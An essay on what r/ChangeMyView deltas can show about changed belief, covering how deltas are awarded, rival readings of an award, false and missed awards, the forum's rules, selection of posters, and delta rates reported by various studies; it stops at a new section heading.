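# What a ChangeMyView delta measures as evidence of changed belief

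## How a delta is awarded and what it could be evidence of

r/ChangeMyView is a discussion forum on the website Reddit where people post an opinion they hold and invite strangers to argue them out of it. When a reply changes someone's view, even in part, that person should answer it with the Greek letter delta (Δ), the mathematician's sign for change. Kal Turnbull founded the forum in 2013, when he was 17. Malone (2017), in *Change My View On Reddit Helps People Challenge Their Own Opinions*, describes him as obsessed with what leads people to change their minds. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have since treated deltas as a log of successful persuasion, and some now use the forum to score arguments that AI systems write. Whether the mark can bear that use depends on what people are doing when they award one.

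The Next Web's *Reddit’s r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019) retells a thread about hospital treatment for overweight people. The original poster (OP), the user who posts the opinion, argued that because hospitals forcibly admit people with anorexia and make them gain weight, they should admit overweight people and make them lose it. A challenger, a user who replies with an argument against the OP's opinion, answered that the difference was urgency. Hospitals take in people with anorexia because of immediate and treatable dangers such as dehydration, low blood sugar or an irregular heartbeat. Being overweight raises the risk of heart disease and diabetes, but it seldom puts anyone in immediate danger, and when it does, hospitals treat that patient too. The OP gave this reply a delta, conceding that a hospital probably would admit an obese person with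 identifiable medical problems and adding that this "speaks to a small part of what I’ve been thinking".

A program called DeltaBot monitors the forum for the mark (Martínez Peguero and Watanabe, *Change My Frame*, 2024) and credits the challenger automatically. Users who can't type the Greek letter can write "!delta" instead. DeltaBot posts a short confirmation under the award and keeps a public leaderboard, the "deltaboard". The challenger's updated total appears beside their username, where later readers can see it. Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery call this total the user's status in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online* (2022).

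Many arguments on the forum end without a delta. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) diagrams an average-sized thread of 54 replies, whose OP wanted to legalise the tontine (a pool of money that pays out each year to whichever members are still alive). One challenger's reply earned a delta. Another challenger argued with the OP for much longer, and both stayed polite, but neither gave way.

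Any user, including the OP, may give a delta to a comment that changed their view, although researchers often count only the OP's. An OP may give several. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) describes a thread whose OP thought the law should treat massive companies and local businesses differently. The post drew over a hundred responses in six hours, and the OP gave three deltas: one to a reply that doubted anyone could define "large" and "small" clearly, one to a reply that pointed out that the law already treats the two differently, and one to a reply that argued the change would hurt the people the OP meant to help.

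### Why researchers use the mark

*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) starts from the difficulty that researchers who study debate outside the laboratory rarely get to observe the moment when an argument works. On ChangeMyView, participants mark that moment with a delta. Tan and colleagues value the delta because it comes from the person whose view is at stake, no experimenter elicits it, and it is attached to a particular reply, whereas a poll would show only that opinion had moved. Several challengers usually reply to the same post, so researchers can also compare a reply that earned a delta with one that didn't while holding the person and the opinion fixed.

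Most other sites have no equivalent of the delta. LessWrong, a discussion site that Na and DeDeo compare with ChangeMyView, has upvotes and downvotes, but an upvote may come from someone who already agreed.

These advantages are a little weaker than they sound. No experimenter asks for a delta, but awarding one is among the forum's rules, and Malone describes a poster who ends with the word "delta" as doing what the forum required. The link to a single reply is also the OP's own account of what persuaded them. Someone who has read fifty replies may credit the one that put the point best, or the one that arrived just as they were changing their mind. In the thread on business law, the three deltas may mean that the OP's opinion moved three times, or that it moved once and the OP thanked everyone who had helped.

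### What a change of view would be

Attitude change is a difference between what a person thinks about an issue before and after an argument. The standard way to detect it is to ask the person's opinion both times. In *Humane Visual AI* (2020), for example, people rated their agreement with six statements, from −3 for "strongly disagree" to +3 for "strongly agree", before and after they saw a visualisation. The Δ in the paper's formulas is the percentage of people who agreed or strongly agreed afterwards minus the percentage who did so before.

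For a single person the arithmetic is simpler still. Write A₀ for the rating before the argument and A₁ for the rating just after it:

attitude change = A₁ − A₀

Persistence is how much of that change remains after a stated time. If A_t is the rating at some later time t, then

share that persists = (A_t − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

Suppose the OP in the hospital thread had started at +3 on forced admission, dropped to +1 after reading the reply, and risen to +2 a month later. The attitude change would be −2, and half of it would have persisted after a month.

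The forum collects none of these numbers. The opening post shows roughly where the OP started, but the OP wrote it to argue for a view and may have stated that view more firmly than they held it. By giving a delta, the OP reports that A₁ differs from A₀. Nobody asks for A_t later, so the forum has no way to track whether the change lasts. A commenter on Caplan's *Change My View* (2015), a post on the economics blog EconLog, wrote that arguments had changed his views on moderately important topics, only for those views to revert or change again later.

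A delta also doesn't show how much the OP's view changed. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, distinguish full reversals, where the OP abandons the original view, from modifications, where the OP revises or qualifies it, and concessions, where the OP acknowledges good points without fully changing their mind. All three can earn a delta. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, reproduce a thread in which the OP had called "be yourself" useless advice. A challenger replied that the same advice sank in only after it had come from both parents, several friends and finally a date, and the OP's award began "you have changed my view". The OP in the hospital thread wrote of "a small part", but DeltaBot adds one point for either award.

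This bears on construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is used to stand for. An accurate count of deltas can still be a poor count of changed minds. Validity also depends on how the measure is used, so the same delta could be good evidence that somebody found a reply helpful but poor evidence that they would vote differently next year. Researchers describe deltas differently. Priniski and Horne (2018) call delta awarding a "proxy of attitude change" in *Attitude Change on Reddit’s Change My View*. Na and DeDeo are more careful at one point, where they put "reported" before "change". Martínez Peguero and Watanabe take deltas to pick out both comments that the community values highly and comments that changed a view.

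### Three readings of a delta

The plainest reading of a delta is that the OP's attitude changed, meaning they believe something at least slightly different after reading the reply. This is what the forum means by the award and what most researchers want it to measure.

The OP may instead have awarded the delta because they judged the reply to be a good argument. People can admire an argument and keep their opinion, either because they have other reasons for that opinion or because the argument concerns a side issue. The concessions that Freeborn and colleagues describe are close to this. A delta awarded for this reason is closer to a grade for the argument than to a report of the OP's own beliefs.

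Finally, an OP may award a delta out of courtesy or because the forum expects it. A challenger has written several careful paragraphs for a stranger, and a delta is the forum's way to say thank you. *Persuasive language* describes the delta as a validation system and the main "persuasion capital" for comments there, distinct from karma, the Reddit-wide score that resembles likes. An OP may also want to appear open-minded. Peter Hurley, then one of the forum's moderators, wrote under Caplan's post that they removed two or three posts on an average day because the poster had no openness to changing their mind. An OP who has argued for hours without conceding anything may look like one of those posters, and awarding a delta is a good way to show otherwise.

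These readings lead to different expectations about evidence that someone could go and collect.

| Evidence | If the attitude changed | If the argument was good | If it was courtesy or norm-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OP's explanation | Names an earlier belief and what replaced it | Praises a point, and may leave the opinion standing | Thanks that would fit almost any reply |
| The challenger's tone | Matters if it makes the OP more willing to reconsider | Matters little between replies with equal content | Matters a great deal |
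| Hiding the challenger's status | May alter delta rates, since people trust a source with a good record | Should alter nothing | May alter delta rates, if OPs defer to well-known regulars |
| Private ratings before and after | Differ | May be the same | Are the same |
| What the OP does months later | Fits the new view, unless the change has faded | Need not differ | Does not differ |
| Outside readers' choice of best reply | Matches the deltas in part, since outsiders start from other views | Matches the deltas closely | Matches only where courtesy and quality coincide |

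(A delta rate is the share of posts, replies or challenged posts that end in a delta. The three denominators give very different figures.)

Some rows separate the readings better than others. Private ratings would separate them best, because an OP who is only being polite has no reason to shade an answer that no challenger will see. Tone is much less useful. If courteous replies earn more deltas, OPs may be returning a courtesy, but people may also find it easier to concede to someone who hasn't insulted them, in which case the attitude change is genuine and courtesy is part of its cause. Status also separates only some of the readings. If the number beside a username affected whether a reply earned a delta, that would count heavily against the good-argument reading, since the words of the reply are the same whether or not the number is showing. It would not count against the attitude reading,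 because people can change their minds when they trust the person replying.

A change in later behaviour is stronger evidence than the lack of one. If OPs act differently months after awarding a delta, and comparable people who awarded none do not, courtesy alone can hardly explain the difference. If OPs act as before, they may never have changed their minds, the change may have worn off, or it may have concerned a point too small to affect anything they do. The OP who conceded "a small part" of a view about hospital admissions, for example, has few occasions to behave differently.

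All three readings can be true of a single award. The OP may have shifted a little, thought the reply was good, and known that a delta was the proper way to say so. Across thousands of awards, the sensible question is how much each of the three contributes, and whether the mix differs between topics such as films and abortion.

### False awards and missed awards

A false award is a delta given without a change of view. In the crudest kind, someone who already opposes an opinion posts it as their own, then announces that a reply has converted them, hoping to sway onlookers. When a reader raised this possibility under Caplan's post, Hurley replied that it did happen but was not so common. The rules forbid it, and he thought such posters were fairly easy to spot because sincere ones don't usually give in completely to the first replies they get. That sign is less likely to expose a fake poster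 who waits before conceding. The polite delta, given by an OP who wants to end a long exchange on good terms, is harder to detect because nothing about it looks odd and moderators have no reason to remove it.

A missed award is a change of view for which no delta is given. If the OP in the hospital thread had written the same explanation but left out the symbol, the change would have been the same, but DeltaBot would have recorded nothing. Newcomers may not know the system, and others forget. Priniski and Horne add that some users may be unwilling to award a delta even when their attitude has changed. The forum's design also causes missed awards. Hurley noted that other users cannot give the OP a delta in the OP's own thread, so a reader persuaded by the opening post has no way to record the change. He also reported that DeltaBot had been broken for a few weeks that summer, while another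 moderator tracked deltas with a separate program. People were still awarding deltas in those weeks, so a delta missing from DeltaBot's record could still appear on the page.

Freeborn and colleagues think deltas understate small shifts in belief, so they regard their findings as conservative about how often persuasion happens. That is right only if missed awards outnumber false ones, which can't be determined from the deltas alone. Even when the two kinds of error balance, they distort comparisons between persuasive and unpersuasive replies. In 100 threads where 20 OPs change their minds, five of the 20 might give no delta while five other OPs give one out of politeness. The total of 20 would be correct, but a quarter of the deltas would be false and a quarter of the real changes would be missing. A researcher studying what persuasive replies have in common would misclassify ten threads,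 and if the polite deltas went mostly to polite challengers, courtesy would look more persuasive than it is.

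## What the rules ask for and what posters say changed

Under Rule 4 of r/ChangeMyView, users should award a delta if they have "acknowledged a change" in their view, and for no other purpose. They must also explain the change, so that the moderators know it is genuine. Sarcastic deltas, joke deltas and "super-upvote" deltas (those that applaud a comment without reporting any change) count as abuse. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the rule as it stood when the team studied the forum in 2021 and 2022. The forum may have reworded it since then, but its main demands are older than the study. In 2016 Tan and colleagues quoted a forum page that asked for "an explanation as to why and how" the view changed, and FEE's *Reddit’s “Change My View” Is Actually Teaching People How to Challenge Ideas* (2019) gives the same condition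 for an award.

Rule 4 sets no minimum size for the change. Under Rule 1, a direct reply need only challenge one aspect of the OP's view, "however minor", and a commenter who changes the OP's mind about that aspect has earned a delta. Researchers sometimes assume a larger change. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which has language models predict deltas, describes the change in its prompt as "a total shift or a substantial adjustment" of the OP's stance. An OP who follows the forum's rules will award some deltas that this definition excludes.

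Rule 4 also requires a delta only from people who have acknowledged a change, for example by writing "fair enough, I was wrong about that." An OP who changes their mind and logs off without saying so has broken no rule.

### How moderators enforce the rule

Moderators sometimes remove courtesy awards. One comment they took down gave a delta because the challenger at least understood why the user felt as they did. But Koshy and colleagues found that moderators often warn users about a Rule 4 violation before removing anything, which they generally don't do under the other rules. In a pilot survey of four of the forum's 19 moderators, one preferred "to let users award deltas for whatever reason they choose", and another saw little reason to remove such a comment and take back the delta. A wrong delta does more harm to a dataset than to the forum, where the researchers say it does little harm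 because deltas are cosmetic and bring no privileges.

Ordinary users were lenient too. The researchers showed reported comments to pairs of users and asked what they would do as moderators. Both users would have removed only 11 of the 262 comments reported under Rule 4, compared with 54 of the 238 reported as rude or hostile. The Rule 4 figure reflects more than tolerance of false awards, because users also report people under that rule for failing to give a delta they owe, and removing a comment makes little sense in that case.

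Users know the delta rule, Rule 4, well. When 798 of them tried to pick the forum's five rules out of a list that included five decoys, they chose Rule 4 most often, and it also received the highest share of positive ratings. An OP who admits to a change of view therefore probably knows that they should award a delta. Rule 3 forbids users to accuse anyone of bad faith, so a reader who suspects that a delta was merely polite has to take it to the moderators instead of challenging it in public.

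### Which of Liz Weeks's beliefs moved

In his 2017 report for NPR, the American public radio network, Malone told the story of one delta, starting with the quarrel that prompted the post. Liz Weeks had told her mother that cash was the most useful present she could get. Her mother took offence, and Weeks wondered whether she was wrong. She posted that money should be an acceptable answer when someone asks an adult what they want for Christmas.

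She started from the principle that a gift should do as much good as possible for the person who receives it. She claimed that cash does this best, and concluded that asking for money is acceptable.

Many challengers attacked the principle because they thought it was cold to judge a present only by its use to the recipient. After 35 pages of debate, Weeks still held the principle. Then someone accepted it but rejected the claim about cash, arguing that people don't always know what is best to buy for themselves. Weeks called this "a very good point", explained why it made sense, and gave a delta.

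So Weeks kept the principle but weakened her claim about cash from "always" to something like "usually". Malone doesn't report whether she gave up the conclusion that cash is acceptable. She didn't have to, because money can be an acceptable gift even if it is sometimes the second-best one. She could have rated the opinion in her post +3 both before and after the exchange, although her rating of "cash always serves the recipient best" would have dropped. A researcher who matched the delta to the post's title would record that Weeks had changed her mind about whether cash is acceptable, which may be false.

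The winning reply also required a smaller change of mind than the ones that failed. She could admit that shoppers make mistakes without giving up the principle, which would have meant rethinking what presents are for. If that pattern is common, deltas will tend to go to challengers who find a minor point on which they are right.

### Reversals, modifications and concessions

Freeborn and colleagues distinguish full reversals, modifications and concessions, which helps to describe how far an OP moved. Deciding that asking for money is unacceptable would have been a full reversal for Weeks. Deciding that it is acceptable unless the giver knows the recipient's needs better than the recipient does would have been a modification. In a concession, she would admit that the challenger had a good point but keep her opinion as it was. The delta she awarded marked a modification of one of her reasons,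 but it may have been only a concession with respect to the opinion in her title. The type depends on which sentence one takes to be "the view".

Freeborn and colleagues used the dataset that Tan and colleagues had released, which labels each comment 1 if it convinced the OP and 0 if it failed. Their statistical models of challengers' rhetoric therefore treat a reversal and a concession alike. Freeborn and colleagues did not count the types of change, and they leave the subtler ones, such as softening and partial concession, to future work.

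Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2025), in *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions*, sort posts by whether the challenger would have to change a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour, but this doesn't show how much anyone changed. Neither set of categories gives the share of deltas that are full reversals, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether a delta means a changed mind.

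### What posters write in their explanations

Because Rule 4 requires an explanation, the forum holds many first-hand accounts of what persuaded people. Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan (2019), in *What Gets Echoed?*, gathered posts and comments from January 2013 to January 2019 and extracted every set of three texts made up of an OP's opinion post, a reply that earned a delta from that OP, and the OP's explanation of the award. They dropped sets with deleted text and kept 37,718. In the oldest 26,000 or so, which they used to train their models, explanations averaged 80 words, replies 218 and original posts 299.

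The researchers wanted to know which words an explanation repeats. They reduced each word to its stem, so that "song" and "songs" would match, and labelled every stem in the post or the reply according to whether it turned up again in the explanation:

y = 1 if the stem appears in the explanation, and y = 0 if it doesn't

About 60% of the words in an explanation had already appeared in the post or the reply, while 39% of the words in a winning reply had appeared in the post. Part of that gap arises because an explanation can repeat words from two texts and a reply from only one. It is more informative that OPs repeated 13.5% of the words that occurred only in the reply, compared with 8.6% of those that occurred only in their own post. They also tended to reuse the reply's verbs rather than their own. Generic thanks wouldn't show this pattern, so explanations as a group do address the particular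 argument that earned the delta.

The choice of words remained hard to predict. The team's best model scored 0.286 on content words (words other than "the", "of" and the like), where 1 is perfect and guessing scored 0.116. Among groups of clues used alone, the most useful for content words was how the post and the reply related to each other, above all whether a word occurred in both. OPs seem to focus their explanations on the points where the reply addressed their own argument.

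But repeated words are not evidence that a belief changed, because people also repeat an argument's words when they rebut it. Atkinson and colleagues left out the OP's other exchanges, so their figures can't show whether OPs echo winning replies more than losing ones. To see what changed, one has to read the explanations. Atkinson and colleagues print five of them, along with the posts and replies that led to them. The last column of the table classifies these five by Freeborn and colleagues' definitions, though another reader might classify one or two differently.

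| Opinion in the post | What the OP wrote in the award | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Most hit music artists today are bad musicians | Had never thought of music as serving different purposes, and can see that pop serves one | Modification |
| The circumstances of a pregnancy have no bearing on whether an abortion is justifiable | Had assumed that opponents of abortion object to ending a life; if they object to murder, circumstances do matter | Modification, close to a full reversal |
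| Ad blockers hurt both consumers and producers | Saving computing resources is a valid reason to use one, but may not make ad blockers worth it | Concession |
| In video games, a character whom the player must escort should move a little slower than the player runs | The challenger could be right that the trouble is having no way to match pace, though slowness itself may be the annoyance | Concession |
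| Everyone should pay the same rate of tax | Answers the challenger's questions one after another, mostly in defence of the flat tax, then suggests raising the minimum wage "if anything" | Unclear; possibly no change |

Five awards are too few to establish proportions, but they differ in ways the delta alone doesn't show. The OP who wrote about abortion names an earlier assumption and what replaced it, as one would expect from a real change of attitude. The OP who wrote about video games reports having been "100% convinced" at first, has doubts while still writing the award, and then decides they are convinced enough for a delta. Any rating of that person's attitude would have depended on when someone took it. The award from the OP who wrote about tax looks false, or at best like an award for a side suggestion. All five entered the dataset as explanations of why an argument persuaded someone.

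Requiring an explanation also does little to stop people from giving a delta out of politeness. Atkinson and colleagues trained a text generator on the explanations to write new ones. For the post about tax, one version produced a comment that called the argument a good point and thanked the commenter for the change of view. Generators of that period tended to repeat phrases that were frequent in their training data, so stock thanks like this were probably frequent in the real explanations too. A person can write the same sentence in five seconds, and the delta will usually stand because moderators are reluctant to take deltas back.

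### Whether one mark understates or inflates change

Freeborn and colleagues think that deltas understate small shifts, but a reader on LessWrong worries that they can overstate change. In *How to not earn a delta change my view*, the reader cites a finding that OPs with longer, more detailed posts were more likely to award a delta, and wonders whether these OPs had changed their minds only on a minor point.

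Both complaints can be right, because the first is about how many people moved and the second is about how far they moved. For example, 100 OPs might all start at +2 on a scale from −3 to +3. Fifty don't move. Forty drop one point to +1, and half of them award a delta. Ten drop four points to −2, and all of them award one. The forum would show 30 deltas, which is fewer than the 50 OPs who moved but three times the number who reversed their opinion. Counting each delta as a four-point change would give 120 points of total movement, when the true total was 80.

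The LessWrong reader's suspicion about detailed posts has a simple basis in probability. Suppose a post makes n separate claims, and challengers have the same independent chance p of shifting the OP on each. The chance that they shift at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an OP has a 10% chance of changing their view on each claim, independently of the others, then making five claims instead of one raises their chance of having to award a delta from 10% to 41%, even though they are no more open-minded about any of them. Real claims aren't independent, and an OP who cares about a topic may defend all five more stubbornly. But because the rule rewards any change, making more claims probably still makes a delta more likely.

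The awards themselves better support the worry about inflated size. The OP in the hospital thread conceded "a small part", Weeks may have kept her conclusion, and the OP who wrote about ad blockers was not sure that the new point made them worthwhile. None of these people reserved deltas for reversals. Freeborn and colleagues' claim depends on OPs withholding deltas for small shifts, even though the rules ask for them. Some OPs surely do, since the forum has a way to report people who owe a delta, but a collection of awards can't show how many.

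A LessWrong proposal, *Suggestion implement a change my view feature*, mentions having big and little deltas for big and little changes. The explanations on ChangeMyView already provide some of this information. A researcher who read a random sample of them could sort the awards by size, set aside those that report no change, and check which belief the OP was talking about. The sorting would still rely on public statements to the person who had just won the argument, and people are not always right about what moved them. It would also correct only one of the two errors, because an OP who shifted by a point and said nothing left no explanation to read.

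## Who posts, and how often deltas are given

Before anyone replies, an OP has chosen whether to post and which opinion to post. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) reports that the forum's rules at the time required OPs to explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters, hold the view themselves, be open to changing it, and be available to start answering replies within three hours. Tan and colleagues quote the forum's description of its posters as people who "accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view". The data therefore mostly exclude people who are sure of an opinion and dislike arguing about it.

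OPs are also unusually heavy users of Reddit. Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues compared them with users of AskReddit, the site's most popular general question forum, in *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (2023). The ChangeMyView group had taken part in an average of 107 Reddit communities, compared with 46 for the AskReddit group, and had written almost four times as many comments. OPs who gave a delta and OPs who didn't were about equally active.

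Freeborn and colleagues add that the forum selects for fluent English and under-represents polarising political topics. But politics in a broad sense is common there. Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022) labelled 500 random posts by hand for *The language of opinion change on social media* and judged 269 of them to be about political, social or national issues.

### Open people and loosely held opinions

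An OP may give a delta because they are open-minded, or because they never cared much about that opinion. One post that Priniski and Horne studied argued that Luigi is a better character than Mario. Its OP could change their mind about that and still be stubborn about everything important. Another OP, who makes a habit of testing their beliefs, might do so by posting a view on abortion that they have held for twenty years.

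The difference matters for anyone who wants to generalise from deltas. An open-minded OP should also be easier to move on opinions they never posted, but if the OP was only weakly attached to the posted opinion, the delta is no evidence about their others. Experimenters can measure open-mindedness and attachment separately. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), a study of how personality and prior belief affect persuasion, online workers marked their stance on a scale from −5 to 5 before they saw any arguments, since earlier research suggested that people with entrenched views seldom change them. ChangeMyView has neither a stance scale nor a personality test.

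OPs also choose when to post. Liz Weeks already wondered whether she was wrong when she posted about cash gifts, so her opinion may have already been changing. In a case like that, the reply that earns the delta gets credit for a change that began before it was written.

Delta rates differ by topic, as one would expect if attachment matters. Jo, Poddar and colleagues (2018), in *Attentive Interaction Model*, used software to sort discussions into 20 topics. OPs gave deltas most readily on food, computers and games, clothing, art, education and everyday life. The three most discussed topics were government, gender and everyday life, and only everyday life was also in the first group. But different people post about food and about government, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of the person from the effect of the opinion.

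### One forum, many delta rates

How often do people on ChangeMyView change their minds? Monti and colleagues' data give three answers. They collected 46,046 posts on social and political topics, which had received 3,690,687 comments. OPs gave deltas to 38,165 of those comments, or 1.0%. Most comments never got any response from the OP, however. OPs answered another 504,550 without giving a delta, so among the comments that an OP either awarded or answered, the rate was

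38,165 / (38,165 + 504,550) = 7.0%

The figure is much higher when counted by post, because a post counts if even one of its comments earned a delta. That was true of 20,239 of the 46,046 posts, or 44%.

The lowest and highest rates are linked by a simple identity:

share of posts with a delta = (share of comments awarded × comments per post) / (awarded comments per successful post)

Deltas went to 1.03% of comments. Posts averaged about 80 comments, and successful posts had about 1.9 awarded comments each, so roughly 44% of posts were successful (1.03% × 80 / 1.9). If a thread draws twice as many comments and the OP gives the same number of deltas, the rate per comment halves, although the OP is no more stubborn.

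Other researchers used different denominators. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), also in the table below, counts threads, a thread being a direct reply to the OP and the exchange that follows.

| Source | Ended in a delta | Out of | Delta rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monti and colleagues | 38,165 | 3,690,687 comments | 1.0% |
| Monti and colleagues | 38,165 | 542,715 comments that the OP awarded or answered | 7.0% |
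| Monti and colleagues | 20,239 | 46,046 posts | 44% |
| Petruzzellis and colleagues | 18,843 | 39,848 posts | 47% |
| Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery | 2,248 | 37,524 challenged posts | 6.0% |
| Jo and colleagues, January 2013 to May 2015 | 1,890 | 42,710 comments that the OP answered | 4.4% |
| Jo and colleagues, May to September 2015 | 509 | 7,356 comments that the OP answered | 6.9% |
| *Have You Been Convinced?* | 327 | 1,822 threads left after filtering | 18% |

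These studies cover different periods and filter the forum differently, so the table can't show a trend. Petruzzellis and colleagues used seven years of social and political posts, much like Monti and colleagues, and got a similar rate. Jo and colleagues kept only the seven topics with the most deltas. Although their two rows use the same kind of denominator, they cover different months, and the rate changes by half.

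The 6.0% from Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery is far below the 44% and 47%. Their restriction to challenged posts can't explain the gap, since dropping unchallenged posts should raise the rate. The difference must come from their period, their other filters or how they matched deltas to posts, and it isn't evidence of a collapse in open-mindedness.

Researchers sometimes set the delta rate themselves. *Have You Been Convinced?* sampled 250 threads with a delta and 250 without from the 1,822 threads, so exactly 50% of its sample has a delta. That is a sensible way to test a program that sorts threads into the two groups, but the 50% doesn't measure how often deltas are given. Researchers can also calculate the rate by user. In Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh's data, 91.3% of users had received no delta, but the users counted include OPs who may never have challenged anybody.

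### When a reply arrives

Tan and colleagues built the dataset that many later studies reuse. It contains 20,626 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, with about 1.26 million posts and replies. They counted only deltas that OPs gave. OPs gave a delta in about 30% of the discussions that had at least ten replies from challengers and one from the OP.

In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Arriving early also helped people who were new to the forum, so the advantage isn't only a result of experienced challengers getting there first. Experience may matter less than it seems. Frequent challengers earned deltas more often than occasional ones, but those with at least 16 attempts did no better in their later attempts than in their first. Either the more successful challengers stay, or challengers take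 on harder posts over time.

Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, found the same pattern in about 700,000 comments on 100,000 posts. They had built a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses and tests them on data. The first reply to a post earned a delta 19.9% of the time and later ones 9.5%. Replies within an hour succeeded 18.4% of the time, but the rate fell to 1.3% for replies that came after a week or more. (The paper is inconsistent about very fast replies: one passage reports a steady decline from the start, another a peak between 30 minutes and two hours.)

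Late replies might fail because the OP has stopped reading. In an analysis limited to replies from the period when the OP was estimated to be still active, the advantage of replying early barely shrank. However, that period was defined to last at least 24 hours, and an OP can easily lose interest within a day. Late replies may also fail because they often repeat earlier ones. An OP who has already conceded a point has no new change of view to award a delta for, even if a later reply argues the point better. A reply without a delta may therefore contain an argument that persuaded the OP when someone else made it.

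Long exchanges hardly ever ended in a delta. Tan and colleagues counted how many times a challenger replied in a conversation with only the OP. Challengers who went back and forth with the OP somewhat were more likely to succeed, but at five replies only about one in 3,000 did, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more did. Exchanges tend to stop when the OP is convinced, so the ones that reach a sixth round are mostly those in which nothing has worked. Their low success rate therefore doesn't show that persistence annoys people.

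The team also looked at whether OPs give in when more people challenge them. Posts with more challengers were more likely to end in a delta, though each extra challenger added less. But within a single branch of a discussion, people tend to argue the same point, and branches with one challenger earned deltas more often than branches of the same length with several. This counts a little against the idea that OPs give deltas because of pressure from a crowd. It isn't decisive, since weak opening replies may be the ones that attract other challengers.

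### Predicting which OPs will give way

If some OPs are much more open than others, their posts might show it. Tan and colleagues took 12,272 posts that had drawn plenty of challenges and at least one answer from the OP, and trained a model on most of them to predict from the post alone whether a delta would follow. They scored it by AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one post whose OP gave a delta and one whose OP didn't. Then

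AUC = the probability that the model gives the first post the higher score

Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The paper's model scored 0.54, so it would order about 54 in 100 such pairs correctly. In a pilot study, people shown two posts and asked which OP was persuadable were right half the time.

In the model, an OP's wording weakly predicted whether they would give a delta. OPs who wrote "I" gave deltas more often than those who wrote "we", as did those who used calmer words. "Help" and "please" were associated with giving a delta, while "certain", "nothing" and "wrong" were associated with not giving one.

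Reading part of the discussion as well may not make a delta much easier to predict. Freeborn and colleagues gave unfinished threads to two versions of the language model Llama 3.1 and asked how likely a delta was. They measured the error by the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if a delta came and 0 if it didn't. Even after the researchers adjusted the forecasts, both versions did slightly worse than a reference forecast based on the overall rate of deltas. Llama 3.1 is an old model, and a current one might do better.

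Openness may still matter even though the outcome is hard to predict. Height is a poor predictor of who scores most among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, the forum's rules may turn away most closed-minded people, leaving OPs who differ less in openness than the public does. The outcome also depends on who happens to reply, which nobody can know from the opening post.

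### Does rarity make OPs typical?

Priniski and Horne argue that OPs may be more like the general public than critics suppose. They collected 500 of the forum's top posts, with over 100,000 comments, and counted deltas awarded by any user. A thread of about 400 comments would yield only two deltas. They write that one would expect about this proportion in the general population, where everyday experience suggests that people rarely change their minds.

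A low rate of deltas per comment doesn't show that few people were persuaded, mainly because of who writes the comments. Two deltas in 400 comments is a rate of 0.5%, but most of those comments come from people trying to persuade the OP or each other, rather than from people who each heard an argument and kept their view. If the OP gave both deltas, the person everybody was trying to persuade was persuaded. Top posts also attract more comments, which lowers the rate. An OP who gives two deltas has a rate of 2.5% in a thread of 80 comments and 0.5% in a thread of 400.

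The comparison also lacks a measured rate of how often people change their minds outside the forum. Everyday experience can't supply one, and few people outside the forum ever receive hundreds of written objections to one opinion. Even if the two rates matched, that wouldn't settle the question, because open-minded people defending firm opinions could change their minds as often as stubborn people defending loosely held ones.

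Priniski and Horne's second argument is that OPs, like everyone else, are harder to move on social and moral issues. They treat these issues as harder in the abstract and in the passage on representativeness, but in the results section they report that attitude change was as common on these issues as on other topics. In their basic model, threads on social and moral issues had about 12% fewer awarded comments, with a 95% interval from 24% fewer to 2% more, so there may be no difference. When the model also accounts for the number of comments and how many contain links, the estimate is 16% fewer, with an interval from 3% to 28% fewer, which excludes zero.

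The two kinds of topic look nearly equal per thread, but threads on social and moral issues drew about 30% more comments and earned about a third fewer deltas per comment. The topic results from Jo and colleagues also suggest that views on politics are harder to change than views on food. Even if moral views are harder to change on the forum, that wouldn't make its users typical, because a group can be far more open than the public on every subject and still change its views less readily on abortion than on thank-you cards.

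### What selection distorts and what it leaves alone

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 1,000 people hold some opinion. Of these, 200 are easy to persuade, and half of them would change their minds after a good discussion. The other 800 are hard to persuade, and one in 20 of them would change their minds. Across the whole group, 140 people would change their minds, or 14%. Now suppose that 90 of the easy group and 40 of the hard group post on the forum. Among these 130 OPs, 47 would change their minds, or 36%. The forum's rate would be more than double the whole group's, even if every delta were sincere.

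So we can't use a delta rate to estimate how persuadable people in general are, whichever denominator we choose. Priniski and Horne concede that the forum's users are motivated to deliberate and may not represent the population. Monti and colleagues think that participants probably select themselves for openness, and want their study repeated on other platforms.

Comparisons within one thread are much safer, because both challengers faced the same OP. For their study of language, Tan and colleagues paired each winning line of argument with a losing one that used similar words under the same post, which gave them 3,456 training pairs. They also required several failed attempts before the OP's last reply, so that the OP was more likely to have seen enough of the competing arguments. Timing could still favour one side, but predicting the winner only from who entered first was right in just 54.3%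 of the training pairs.

Each of these pairs needs a winning reply, so it can only come from an OP who gave a delta. This excludes the OPs who gave none, about 70% of those in the busier discussions. The sample is therefore selected twice, first when people decided to post and again when researchers kept only those who gave a delta. A feature that separates winning replies from losing ones in this group may be useless, or even harmful, with someone who never asked anyone to change their view.

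## Which replies earn deltas: content, tone and courtesy

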